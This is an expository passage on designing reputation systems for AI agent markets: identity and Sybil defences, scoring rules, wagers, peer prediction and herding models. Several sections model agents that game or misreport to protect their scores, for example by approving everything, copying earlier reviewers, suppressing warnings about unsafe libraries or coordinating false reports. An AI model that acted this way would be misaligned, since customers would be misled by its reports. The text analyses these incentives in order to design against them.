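The result also depends on random pairing and an accurate public history. If an operator could pair two of its own new accounts, the accounts would cooperate with each other and both become established without paying dues. A market that lets agents choose their partners therefore needs a defence against Sybil attacks before dues can deter whitewashing.

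### Entry fees and irreplaceable identifiers

An entry fee for each identifier can replace dues. Unlike a bond, it doesn't require an authority to decide who misbehaved. If the operator shares the fees among existing members, the group as a whole loses no money. But newcomers who expect to stay only briefly may not get their fee back, and the payments give others a reason to stay after they have lost interest. A slow registration process also discourages name changes, but it takes up everyone's time.

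Fees that the operator keeps can exclude honest people with little money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy members mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor members do. At 10% turnover, paying the fee again must hurt a returning cheat by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For a wealthy member, the fee must therefore be about 111. A poor member would stay away because they can expect to gain only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

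Deterrence depends on the resources an agent needs to add one more identity, which *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines. If a system demands computing power from each account but one machine can serve a hundred accounts, adding the hundredth takes almost no extra computing power.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single identifier. An intermediary issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each arena, such as an auction site or a group of support forums. Ordinary identifiers remain available, but everyone cheats those who use them, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. The mild rule of punishing only recent offenders then works again, and newcomers can expect full cooperation from the start.

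The intermediary need not learn which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the technique, a blind signature, to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new identifier on a sheet, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it.
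3. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the sheet, which the applicant takes out and shows to others as proof.

Honest newcomers owe no dues and need no large sum of money, but they must be able to prove who they are. Someone who loses the key to their identifier may be unable to get another, because the intermediary does not know which one to cancel. An identifier that covers a wider arena also connects more of a person's life. If one identifier covered every auction site, a cheat's bad record on one site would be visible on all the others, but a seller of both sex toys and children's toys might have good reason to keep the two records apart.

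### What carries an AI agent's reputation

A person who changes names is still the same person, but a software agent's reputation record could be attached to any of several things: the model, a running copy of it, the account or the principal. A penalty deters misconduct only if it affects someone who can change how the agent behaves.

Thousands of agents may run on the same model. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents with similar training data and prompts often make identical mistakes, so one agent's failure is evidence about the others. But if an agent fails because its operator skipped safety checks, lowering the model's reputation score would mostly hurt operators who did nothing wrong, and the operator at fault would bear only a tiny part of the loss. The penalty would also affect the developer, who can repair a defect in the model but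 cannot correct one customer's careless instructions.

A record could instead follow each running copy. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an agent instance as a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links to the aircraft's incident and maintenance history. Such an identifier helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it is a weak target for penalties because an instance may last only a few minutes and be gone before anyone discovers the fault.

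Agents can also be copied. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent's identity, memory and code as persistent, and its model and server as replaceable. This raises the question of whether two processes with the same memory are both the original. If both inherit the agent's record, they can use one reputation to commit two thefts at once. This doubles the possible gain without putting more reputation at risk, so an exposure limit would have to cover all copies together.

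An account lasts longer than a running copy of a model, and several copies can share it. But customers cannot see which model is behind the account, and Mittal warns that a provider can silently switch models. Under Mittal's proposal, a change of version cancels the earlier evidence and triggers new tests. This keeps customers from relying on an outdated record, but an operator who updates often never builds up much reputation to lose. If the rule also cancelled bad evidence, an operator could clear an account's bad record by installing an update. It would be safer to cancel only the evidence of skill and keep any findings of dishonesty.

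An operator can also sell the account. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end. This could help with agents that have a known retirement date, because the operator would want to protect the resale price. But the buyer gets a reputation it did not earn and may prefer to exploit it.

Penalties should usually fall on the principal, who can choose a better model, pay for checks, restrict the agent's permissions or shut it down. If failures also count against the principal, the principal can't escape them by copying, updating or re-registering the agent, or by selling the account. Records for each account and model version are still useful because they help customers predict how the next job will go. When many principals suffer from the same defect in a model, its developer should bear part of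 the penalty.

### Whether penalising principals is enough

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding an agent's human principal responsible is not enough. The principal may be in another country or unable to pay, and even a careful one cannot foresee or monitor every decision the agent makes. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a group of AI systems that pursue the same goals.

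Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an AI agent could resemble the twins in either case, and their behaviour may not reveal which.

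A direct penalty works only on agents that learn of it and adjust their plans. Arbel and colleagues argue that capable agents already respond to incentives this way. Johnson's point about agents without lasting memory also applies here.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Owners would have to disclose who they are, and every action would need a digital certificate. The managing AI could give others limited permissions, such as purchases up to $100, and investigators could trace any action through these permissions to the owner. Arbel and colleagues predict that managing AIs would guard the company's money and computing power by sharing control only with AIs that have the same goals.

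An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. An owner could therefore whitewash by putting in very little, letting the A-corp fail and setting up another. To discourage this, Arbel and colleagues rely on the cost of registration and capital, and on courts that can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little money. Public ownership records would also let customers connect the new company with the old one.

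### Linking agents to people without naming them

Other proposals link agents to people or companies without requiring a new kind of company. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully solved how to verifiably link a user, the code and responsibility for the code. In Chan and colleagues' version, called identity binding, someone verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver.

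Reid and colleagues propose also limiting each person to one basic credential. One person could still run many agents, but a reputation system could detect that agents A, B and C share a principal with D and disregard their praise of D. It may already be normal for one person to run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

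*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a protocol that carries an operator's violations over to any agent the operator registers later. It also requires both parties to sign each recorded interaction, and it penalises agents with endorsements from fewer than three fields of activity. The signatures show that both accounts agreed to the record, but an operator who owns both accounts can supply both signatures. It is still an open question how well the protocol's thresholds withstand attackers.

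Linking agents to people raises a privacy objection. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every automated client. According to earlier research it cites, requests for sensitive information scare users away, and it is hard to establish a single issuer trusted worldwide. The proposal would leave identity checks to states, which already carry them out.

Chan and colleagues reply that a link to a person need not be public. It might be visible only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case, or others might learn only that a real person is responsible. Another system, SyRA, gives each user one pseudonym per context and prevents anyone from linking a user's pseudonyms across contexts. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier and involves the same compromise, because a principal with a ruined record in one context starts clean in the next.

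A limit per person also fails if people sell or lend their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about systems such as World ID, which uses biometric checks to give each human a single credential. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their identity, but someone planning a large enough fraud could pay them well for it. Biometric checks also cannot show that an agent is unique. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), copying an agent costs almost nothing, so showing uniqueness would need some other basis, such as a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit.

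Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer and no deployed reputation system that resists Sybil attacks well enough. Cancelling a credential is also difficult without a central provider that can notify everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems use credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents. Until a trusted issuer exists, open markets have to rely largely on fees and on worse terms for newcomers.

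## Rules for how much a failed claim should cost

Once a system can attach a failed claim to a lasting identity, its designer has to decide how much reputation the agent should lose. Careless claims remain profitable if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large discourages agents from making claims that are probably right.

### True-or-false claims

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct claim, loses 9 for a false one and gets nothing for staying silent. If it is 80% sure, making the claim earns it an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it does better to stay silent. At 95%, the average is 0.5 points. The agent breaks even at 90%.

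In general, let p be the agent's confidence in the claim, g the reward for being right and L the loss for being wrong. The agent gains by speaking when pg > (1 − p)L, or

p > L/(g + L).

To make agents assert a claim only when their confidence in it exceeds a threshold t, a designer sets the loss for a false claim at t/(1 − t) times the reward for a true one. A threshold of 75% requires a loss of 3 points for each point of reward, 90% requires 9, and 99% requires 99.

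A higher threshold prevents false claims but also suppresses true ones. Suppose an agent has looked at 100 libraries. It is 55% sure that each of the first 20 is safe, 65% sure about each of the next 20, and 75%, 85% and 95% sure about those in the remaining three groups of 20. If its confidence is accurate, 75 of the 100 are safe.

| Loss for a false claim | Confidence needed | "Safe" claims made | False claims | True claims withheld |
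|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 60 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | 4 | 39 |
| 9 | 90% | 20 | 1 | 56 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Raising the loss from 4 to 9 prevents three false claims and suppresses 17 true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much true claims help listeners and false ones harm them. If a true claim saves them one hour and a false one wastes 50, they benefit from hearing a claim only when it is at least 98% likely to be true. Setting the loss at 50 times the reward gives the agent the same threshold for making it.

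These figures hold only if users discover every false claim. If they discover only 40% of them and the rest earn the usual reward, the threshold for a loss of 9 falls from 90% to 75%. The loss would have to rise to 24 to restore the 90% threshold.

An unsure agent can also check a claim before making it. Suppose it is 80% sure, a correct claim earns 1, and a check would settle the question. If a false claim loses 1, an unchecked claim is worth 0.6 on average and a checked one is worth 0.8 minus the effort of checking, so the agent checks only if that effort is below 0.2. If a false claim loses 4 or more, an unchecked claim is no longer worth making, and the agent checks whenever the effort is below 0.8. Raising the loss beyond 4 gives this agent no further reason to check.

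Some reputation scores imply a confidence threshold that their designers never chose. Johnson's score divides successes by successes plus failures, so a new claim raises an agent's expected score only if its chance of success exceeds the current score. A newcomer at 0.50 gains from any claim that is more than 50% likely to succeed. An agent at 0.98 that cares only about its score would stay silent unless it was more than 98% sure, even if a claim it was 95% sure of would be very useful to others.

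### Claims with a stated confidence

When an agent says "safe" under a 90% threshold, listeners can't tell whether it is 91% or 99.9% sure. Asking for a probability gives them more information, but the penalty then has to be set so that the agent does best by reporting the probability it actually believes.

One possible penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that says 70% loses 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. This linear penalty encourages agents to exaggerate their confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, squares the distance instead. The table shows the average score, which is 1 minus the penalty, for an agent that believes an event is 70% likely.

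| Reported probability | Linear score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the linear penalty, the agent does best to claim certainty. With the Brier score, it does best to report 70%. If the agent believes p and reports y, its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)².

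The agent cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when the agent reports what it believes, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that the linear rule also has a legitimate use. If the question is about a quantity, such as how many days a repair will take, the rule leads the agent to report its median estimate. But for a yes-or-no event that the agent believes is 70% likely, the median is "yes".

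Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. Under the Brier score, an agent whose prediction fails loses 0.36 if it said 60%, 0.81 if it said 90% and 0.98 if it said 99%. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, which is 0.92, 2.30 and 4.61 for the same predictions. Under this rule, an agent that was certain and wrong would lose an infinite amount, which no reputation can cover.

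The choice of rule can also change which agent scores better. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster reports 90% while another reports 51%. The second forecaster scores better on average under the Brier score, but the first does under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

A proper rule stays proper if the designer multiplies all scores by the same positive number. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses this to make effort worthwhile. A check that settled the question for the agent in the table would raise its expected Brier score from 0.79 to 1, a gain of 0.21. If the check costs 5 units, it is worth making only if each point of score is worth more than about 24 units.

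All of this assumes that each point is worth the same to the agent. Suppose an agent loses its permission to review when its balance falls below a threshold, and its balance is just above that threshold. It may report 50% whatever it believes, because the penalty is then 0.25 whether the claim turns out true or false, and it avoids the risk of a larger one. Miller and colleagues suggest rewarding such agents with lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so even a cautious agent will try to maximize the number of tickets it expects to receive.

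### Wagers between agents

Someone has to supply the points that a scoring rule pays out. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a system in which the participants supply them. Each participant first deposits a stake and then reports a probability. After the event, a participant's profit is

stake × (own score − average score),

where the average covers all participants and weights each by its stake. Scores have to lie between 0 and 1, as Brier scores do.

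Suppose A stakes 10 and reports a 90% chance of an event, while B stakes 30 and reports 60%. If the event happens, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.84. The stake-weighted average is 0.8775, so A gains 10 × (0.99 − 0.8775) = 1.125 and B loses the same amount. If the event does not happen, A scores 0.19, B scores 0.64 and the average is 0.5275, so A loses 10 × (0.5275 − 0.19) = 3.375 to B.

A participant that cares only about its average profit does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. B also can't gain by dividing its 30 among three accounts, because three stakes of 10 on the same forecast win or lose the same total as one stake of 30. With reputation points, this protection holds only if new accounts come with no free points, since otherwise B could increase its total stake by opening more accounts.

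Lambert and colleagues list seven desirable properties, including a balanced budget, honest reporting and resistance to fake identities, and prove that this family of mechanisms has them all. Five of the seven are enough to rule out every other mechanism with smooth payouts. The result also limits how severe a self-financed penalty can be. Nobody can win more than they staked, and anyone who reports a probability other than 0 or 1 gets part of their stake back. A, which reported 90%, gets back at least 1.9 of its 10 points. One variant increases the possible gains and losses by tossing a coin and, on tails, using a cruder score that is 1 for a forecast on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

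A and B each expect, based on their own beliefs, to gain 0.675 from the wager. They cannot both be right, and if each took the other's forecast seriously, they might not want to bet. Lambert and colleagues cite a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey that fully rational agents who start from the same beliefs should not trade in a zero-sum market. The later *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, by Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), therefore designs the mechanism for people who do not change their beliefs in response to what others do.

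When participants disagree, another participant can also guarantee itself a profit by reporting a probability within a certain range, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. For example, if C knows the reports of A and B, it can stake 10 on the weighted average of those reports, 67.5%. C then gains 0.135 whether or not the event happens, even if it knows nothing about the event.

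A self-financed wager penalises an agent only for being less accurate than the others, so no agent loses points when they all agree. If ten reviewing agents run on the same model and all report that a library is 90% likely to be safe, none of them loses anything when the library proves malicious. Designers who want to penalise shared mistakes have to add a separate penalty.

### Capping influence at earned credit

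A system can also control how much an agent's next claim counts. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes one such algorithm, the influence limiter, which they introduced in 2007. They had in mind sites such as Digg, where people could pay to have articles rated highly.

The algorithm processes ratings in order and records how much each one changes the site's prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item, the algorithm gives credit to raters who made the prediction more accurate and takes credit from those who made it less accurate. On the next item, it limits each rater's influence so that the harm the rater could do is at most its credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept from them.

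Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so each new account has an allowance of 0.01, and the system measures error by the Brier penalty. The system currently puts the chance that a library is safe at 50%, which has an error of 0.25 whether or not the library is safe. A newcomer wants to raise the prediction to 100%, but can only raise it to about 51%. If the library turned out to be unsafe, that change would increase the error to about 0.26, which would use the newcomer's whole allowance. If the library proves safe, the change will have reduced the error by about 0.01, and the allowance will double to about 0.02. After eight successes of this kind, the newcomer can move a prediction from 50% to 100%.

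An attacker can use its credit to mislead people, but only after improving other predictions by nearly as much. Its net damage never exceeds 0.01 per account, or 1 for 100 accounts. Raters also earn credit only for useful ratings. Trivial entries can build a high score under Johnson's rule, but here confirming a prediction already at 99% can reduce the error by at most 0.0001.

The bound limits prediction errors, not financial losses. An attacker could build a reputation on harmless libraries and use it to mislead people about one that thousands of companies use, unless the system gave more weight to errors that could do more harm. Resnick and Sami also measure only the immediate effect of each rating. They warn that a rating could make the algorithm evaluate later ones wrongly, and they leave that problem open.

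This protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because the system ignores part of what they know until they have earned credit. The information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 doubles that limit. Resnick and Sami proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a random guesser. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake identities would have to ignore everybody. Friedman and Resnick's "dues" put newcomers at a similar disadvantage. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) later proposed a reputation system with a strong guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions.

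### Contests for the top rank

Proper scoring rules produce honest forecasts when an agent wants the highest average score. In many markets, agents want to rank above their competitors instead. In an analysis first published in 2018, Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better Brier score. The first believes an event is 80% likely, and the second believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first considers 20% likely. By reporting 95%, the first would win whenever the event happens, and so would expect to win with 80% probability.

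The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, described doing something similar. The winner modelled the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. According to the post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, prizes for the top few cause more distortion when there are fewer questions.

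Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their alternative is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

0.5 + 0.5 × (own Brier score − rival's Brier score).

The forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports 80% and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

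The drawback is that the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the other. With one event and two forecasters, no mechanism that rewards honest reporting can do better under mild conditions. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win if the events are independent. Reports about copies of the same library are not independent, so a thousand of them would provide little more evidence than one.

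When a marketplace sends every job to its highest-rated agent, agents compete for rank and have a reason to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. Dividing the jobs in proportion to Brier scores would not restore honesty either, because the total of all scores depends on the outcome, which changes the share of jobs each point brings. An agent whose true estimate is 80% and who faces a rival reporting 90% would do best to report about 72%. The lottery avoids this by subtracting the rival's score instead of dividing by the total.

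### Claims that nobody can check

Scores, wagers and influence limits all need an outcome to check the claim against. Many claims have none, or it arrives too late. For example, there may never be a record of whether a book is good or a code review was thorough. Customer complaints can fill some of the gap, but only for faults that customers notice.

Miller and colleagues compare raters with one another instead. In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A buyer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. Even after a bad experience, a buyer should expect the next buyer to have about a 54% chance of a good one. If the system paid buyers just for agreeing with each other, this buyer would earn more on average by falsely reporting a good experience.

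Their method, peer prediction, works in three steps:

1. A buyer reports a good or bad experience.
2. The system uses this report to calculate the probability that another buyer will report a good experience. The probability is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one.
3. The system scores this probability against the other buyer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who honestly reports a bad experience scores −0.69 on average. Falsely reporting a good experience would lower the buyer's average score to −0.75, because it would commit the buyer to a forecast that is too optimistic. Honesty is therefore the best choice for each buyer as long as the others are honest. The difference is only 0.06, so if someone offered the buyer 5 units for false praise, the system would have to multiply all scores by around 80 to outweigh the bribe.

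The system must know how common good products are and how often products of each quality please buyers. It can estimate both from past ratings. Product quality also has to stay constant. Miller and colleagues note that a seller who varied the quality of service could break the connection between one buyer's experience and the next. An operator who keeps changing the model behind an agent might do the same.

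A more basic weakness of peer prediction is that buyers can all agree to report good experiences whatever happens. In the example, each would then get about −0.34, rather than an average of −0.63 if everyone were honest. No buyer would gain by being the only honest one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) finds that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and shows how to make it so in a symmetric setting where each rater observes one of two signals.

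Other designs make uninformative agreement less profitable. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), participants can still all make the same uninformative report, but they earn nothing from it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a mechanism that uses several tasks and pays honest raters strictly more than raters who report without looking at the tasks. It rewards agreement on a shared task only by the amount it exceeds agreement across unrelated tasks, so a rater who always says "good" gains nothing.

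Coordinated lying is harder to rule out. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved that a large class of mechanisms that don't rely on knowledge of the raters' shared prior beliefs can't reward honesty strictly more than a scheme in which everyone swaps the labels. If all reviewers call safe libraries unsafe and unsafe ones safe, their reports agree as much as honest reports would.

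Raters can also agree on something true but superficial. Code reviewers could all judge a library by its number of downloads, which is quick to look up and the same for everyone. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies raters with more than one signal available, and proves that no universal peer-prediction mechanism makes honesty the most attractive equilibrium in every setting. It also shows that a simpler mechanism, which verifies a few randomly chosen reports and ignores what other raters say, needs fewer checks than any universal mechanism that combines checks with peer prediction. A designer who can verify some reports may therefore do better to base penalties on those checks alone.

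### Slashing voters with low reputations

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, combine voting, reputation and money penalties in a design for checking the written reasoning of language models. The system breaks the reasoning into segments and assigns each one to computer programs, language models or people, who vote on whether it is sound. Only the human auditors have reputations. An auditor's reputation r lies between 0 and 1, and after each vote it becomes

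new r = (1 − γ) × old r + γ × (1 if the vote was correct, otherwise 0).

γ sets how quickly reputations change. If γ is 0.1, an auditor's reputation of 0.70 rises to 0.73 after a correct vote and falls to 0.63 after an incorrect one.

A correct vote earns a reward. After an incorrect vote, the system slashes the auditor with probability

lowest chance + (highest chance − lowest chance) × (1 − r).

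In the worked example of Huang and colleagues, the reward is 6, the penalty is 8, and the chance of slashing ranges from 20% for a perfect reputation to 50% for the worst. An incorrect vote therefore costs an auditor at 1.0 an average of 1.6, and an auditor at 0 an average of 4. Over time, an auditor's average reputation approaches the share of its votes that were correct, so these settings imply the following earnings:

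| Auditor | Correct votes | Chance of slashing after an error | Average earnings per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a 30% error rate | 70% | 29% | 3.50 |
| Approves everything when 80% of segments are sound | 80% | 26% | 4.38 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 35% | 1.60 |
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | 50% | −4.00 |

The penalties deter an auditor who always votes wrongly, but an auditor who approves everything does no work and earns more than a careful one. Random guessers lost money in the simulations by Huang and colleagues, but at the payoffs in the table, a guesser would lose money only if they were wrong more than about 65% of the time.

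Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of segments are correct, so they recognise the danger of auditors approving segments automatically. To counter this, they plant segments with known errors, some obvious and some subtle. Careful auditors approve fewer of the difficult segments, while those who approve everything have the same high approval rate throughout. The planted errors provide ground truth, so this part of the design relies on spot checks rather than agreement.

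For all other segments, a live system can judge a vote only by comparing it with the group's verdict, which can be wrong. The theoretical analysis in *TRUST* finds voting rules that are more than 99.99% accurate, but it assumes that auditors make errors independently, at rates of 5% for language models and 30% for people. Adding more language models to a vote does not correct an error that they share. In a test on 200 samples of reasoning with known errors, the system was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote.

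When the group is wrong, the formulas lower the reputation of the auditors who were right and expose them to slashing. Auditors must commit to their votes before they see anyone else's, which prevents copying, but an auditor can still guess what the majority will say and vote the same way. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a segment contains an error but thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will miss it. An honest vote would then have only a 20% chance of being counted as correct, and a larger penalty would give the auditor more reason to approve the segment.

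## Models of how reputational stakes distort honest behaviour

The auditor that approves a flawed segment to match the majority is protecting itself against a wrong verdict. But agents can have reasons to misreport even when the truth always comes out, because customers judge an agent's skill or honesty by its reports, and an agent can sometimes make a better impression by saying something it does not believe.

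### Copying earlier reports

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. Their model also applies to code reviewers. Suppose two reviewers examine the same library in turn, and the second hears the first one's report. Half of all reviewers are skilled and right 90% of the time, and the other half only guess. Nobody knows which kind a reviewer is, including the reviewer. The library is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Everyone eventually learns which, and customers then revise their opinion of both reviewers.

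The first reviewer says "safe", but the second finds signs of danger. The two findings cancel out, so the second reviewer again puts the chance that the library is safe at 50%. Scharfstein and Stein assume that skilled people tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two skilled reviewers always reach the same finding. If customers expect honest reports, the second reviewer's choice has these effects on their belief that it is skilled, which starts at 50%:

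| Second reviewer's report | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", its own finding | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| "Safe", copied from the first | 66% | 33% | 50% |

If two skilled reviewers would always agree, disagreement shows that at least one reviewer is unskilled. A reviewer who is wrong alone therefore loses far more reputation than one who makes the same mistake as the other reviewer. This leads the second reviewer to copy the first, and customers who understand this learn nothing from the second report. AI agents that run on the same model may be close to this case.

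Shared mistakes make copying more likely but aren't necessary for it, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*. With independent mistakes and even starting odds, the second reviewer in the example would be indifferent between honesty and copying. Uneven starting odds can make copying the better choice. Suppose 60% of libraries are safe. A first report of "safe" raises the probability that the library is safe to 78%, and a contrary finding by the second reviewer brings it back to 60%. "Safe" is still the likelier answer, so the second reviewer says "safe" whatever it found. In a long enough line of reviewers, copying starts whatever the initial odds.

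This can harm customers. A customer who needs to be 67% sure that a library is safe before installing it would install this one after the first report. It would not install the library if it knew both reviewers' findings, but the second reviewer hides the warning by reporting "safe".

Reviewers cannot copy each other if they submit sealed reports at the same time. In the example with 60% safe libraries, both would then report honestly. But the system has to prevent leaks and pay several reviewers to do the same work, and reviewers cannot build on each other's findings.

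Agents can also disguise their failures by choosing when to report them. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev describe decision makers who delay abandoning a failed project until a shock hits the whole industry, so that their own failure blends in with the others. A fixed deadline for reporting results would remove this option.

Copying becomes less attractive when agents have a good idea of their own ability. Skilled agents can then risk disagreeing with the first report, but Ottaviani and Sørensen find that some less able agents also contradict it to look skilled. Customers then get dissent with little evidence behind it.

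### Reporting what customers already expect

An expert has a reason to misreport even when there is nobody to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), an expert receives private evidence about a fact and sends a report to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the fact and uses it and the report to judge the expert's ability. In the main version of the model, the expert does not know its own ability and cares only about the evaluator's opinion. "Cheap talk" means that the choice of report does not directly affect the expert's payoff.

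With two possible answers, the expert reports honestly only if neither is too likely beforehand. If experts are right 70% of the time on average, like the reviewers above, the initial probability of "safe" has to be between 30% and 70%. If 80% of libraries are safe, a reviewer who finds signs of danger still believes the library is 63% likely to be safe, so it says "safe". This also explains the copying in the earlier example, where the first report raised the probability of "safe" from 60% to 78%, outside the range in which the second reviewer would be honest.

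The problem is worst for rare flaws, which are mainly what customers need reviewers to find. If 95% of libraries are safe, reviewers would have to be right at least 95% of the time on average before one would report a flaw.

When the answer can take many values, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium. Suppose a repair usually takes 10 days, and an expert's own evidence points to 20. If the evidence is as reliable as past experience, the best estimate is 15. A customer who expects experts to report their raw evidence will suspect that a report of 20 comes from an unskilled expert, so the expert looks better by reporting 15.

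Customers who understand that the expert shades its estimates no longer take the numbers literally, so the expert cannot communicate a precise estimate. In one version of the model, the expert can still credibly say whether the repair will take more or less time than usual. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, similarly found that an expert can convey the direction of its information but not its strength. Customers are not misled on average, but they learn less than the expert knows. This loss need not benefit anyone, because shading does not raise the expert's average reputation when customers expect it.

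Experts who know their own ability may err in the opposite direction, by exaggerating. They have a reason to do so if customers expect them to report their best estimate instead of their raw evidence, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

Sealed reports do not solve this problem. When several experts with independent information report at once, each generally has the same incentives as it would alone. If they all know that 80% of libraries are safe, they will all say "safe". A contest that only the best expert wins may give them a reason to differ, but they might then do so without good evidence.

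A better remedy is to reward correct dissent. Suppose a correct report of "safe" earns 1 point, a correct report of "unsafe" earns k points, and a wrong report earns nothing. With 80% of libraries safe and reviewers who are right 70% of the time, the following values of k make honesty the best choice:

| Share of libraries that are safe | A reviewer who finds danger reports it if | A reviewer who finds none says "safe" if |
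|---|---|---|
| 80% | k is above 1.7 | k is below 9.3 |
| 95% | k is above 8.1 | k is below 44 |

Reviewers suppress warnings if the reward is too small and invent them if it is too large. The designer therefore needs rough estimates of how often flaws occur and how accurate reviewers are, and must eventually find out which libraries were safe. The points also have to matter more to the reviewer than the impression its report makes. Even under a proper scoring rule, customers may ignore the score and judge the reviewer's ability from each report.

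### Withholding advice that a biased adviser would give

An adviser may also fear for its reputation for honesty. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants to help but worries about looking biased if it gives true advice. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If the social scientist says so, a policy maker will be more likely to think them racist and discount the scientist's advice on other subjects. The social scientist may therefore recommend a policy they think is mistaken.

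The same could happen to an agent that advises a customer on how much to spend on a commercial library. The library is equally likely to be worth buying or not, and the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time. A good adviser wants what is best for the customer. A biased one, which might receive a commission, always wants the customer to spend more. The customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is good, and learns after the decision whether the library was worth buying. If good advisers are honest and biased ones always recommend the library, the customer revises that belief as follows:

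| Advice | Outcome | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | The library was worth buying | 43% |
| Buy | It was not | 20% |
| Don't buy | Either | 100% |

Even a correct recommendation to buy lowers the adviser's reputation, because biased advisers always recommend the library when it is worth buying, while good ones, whose evidence is sometimes wrong, recommend it only 75% of the time.

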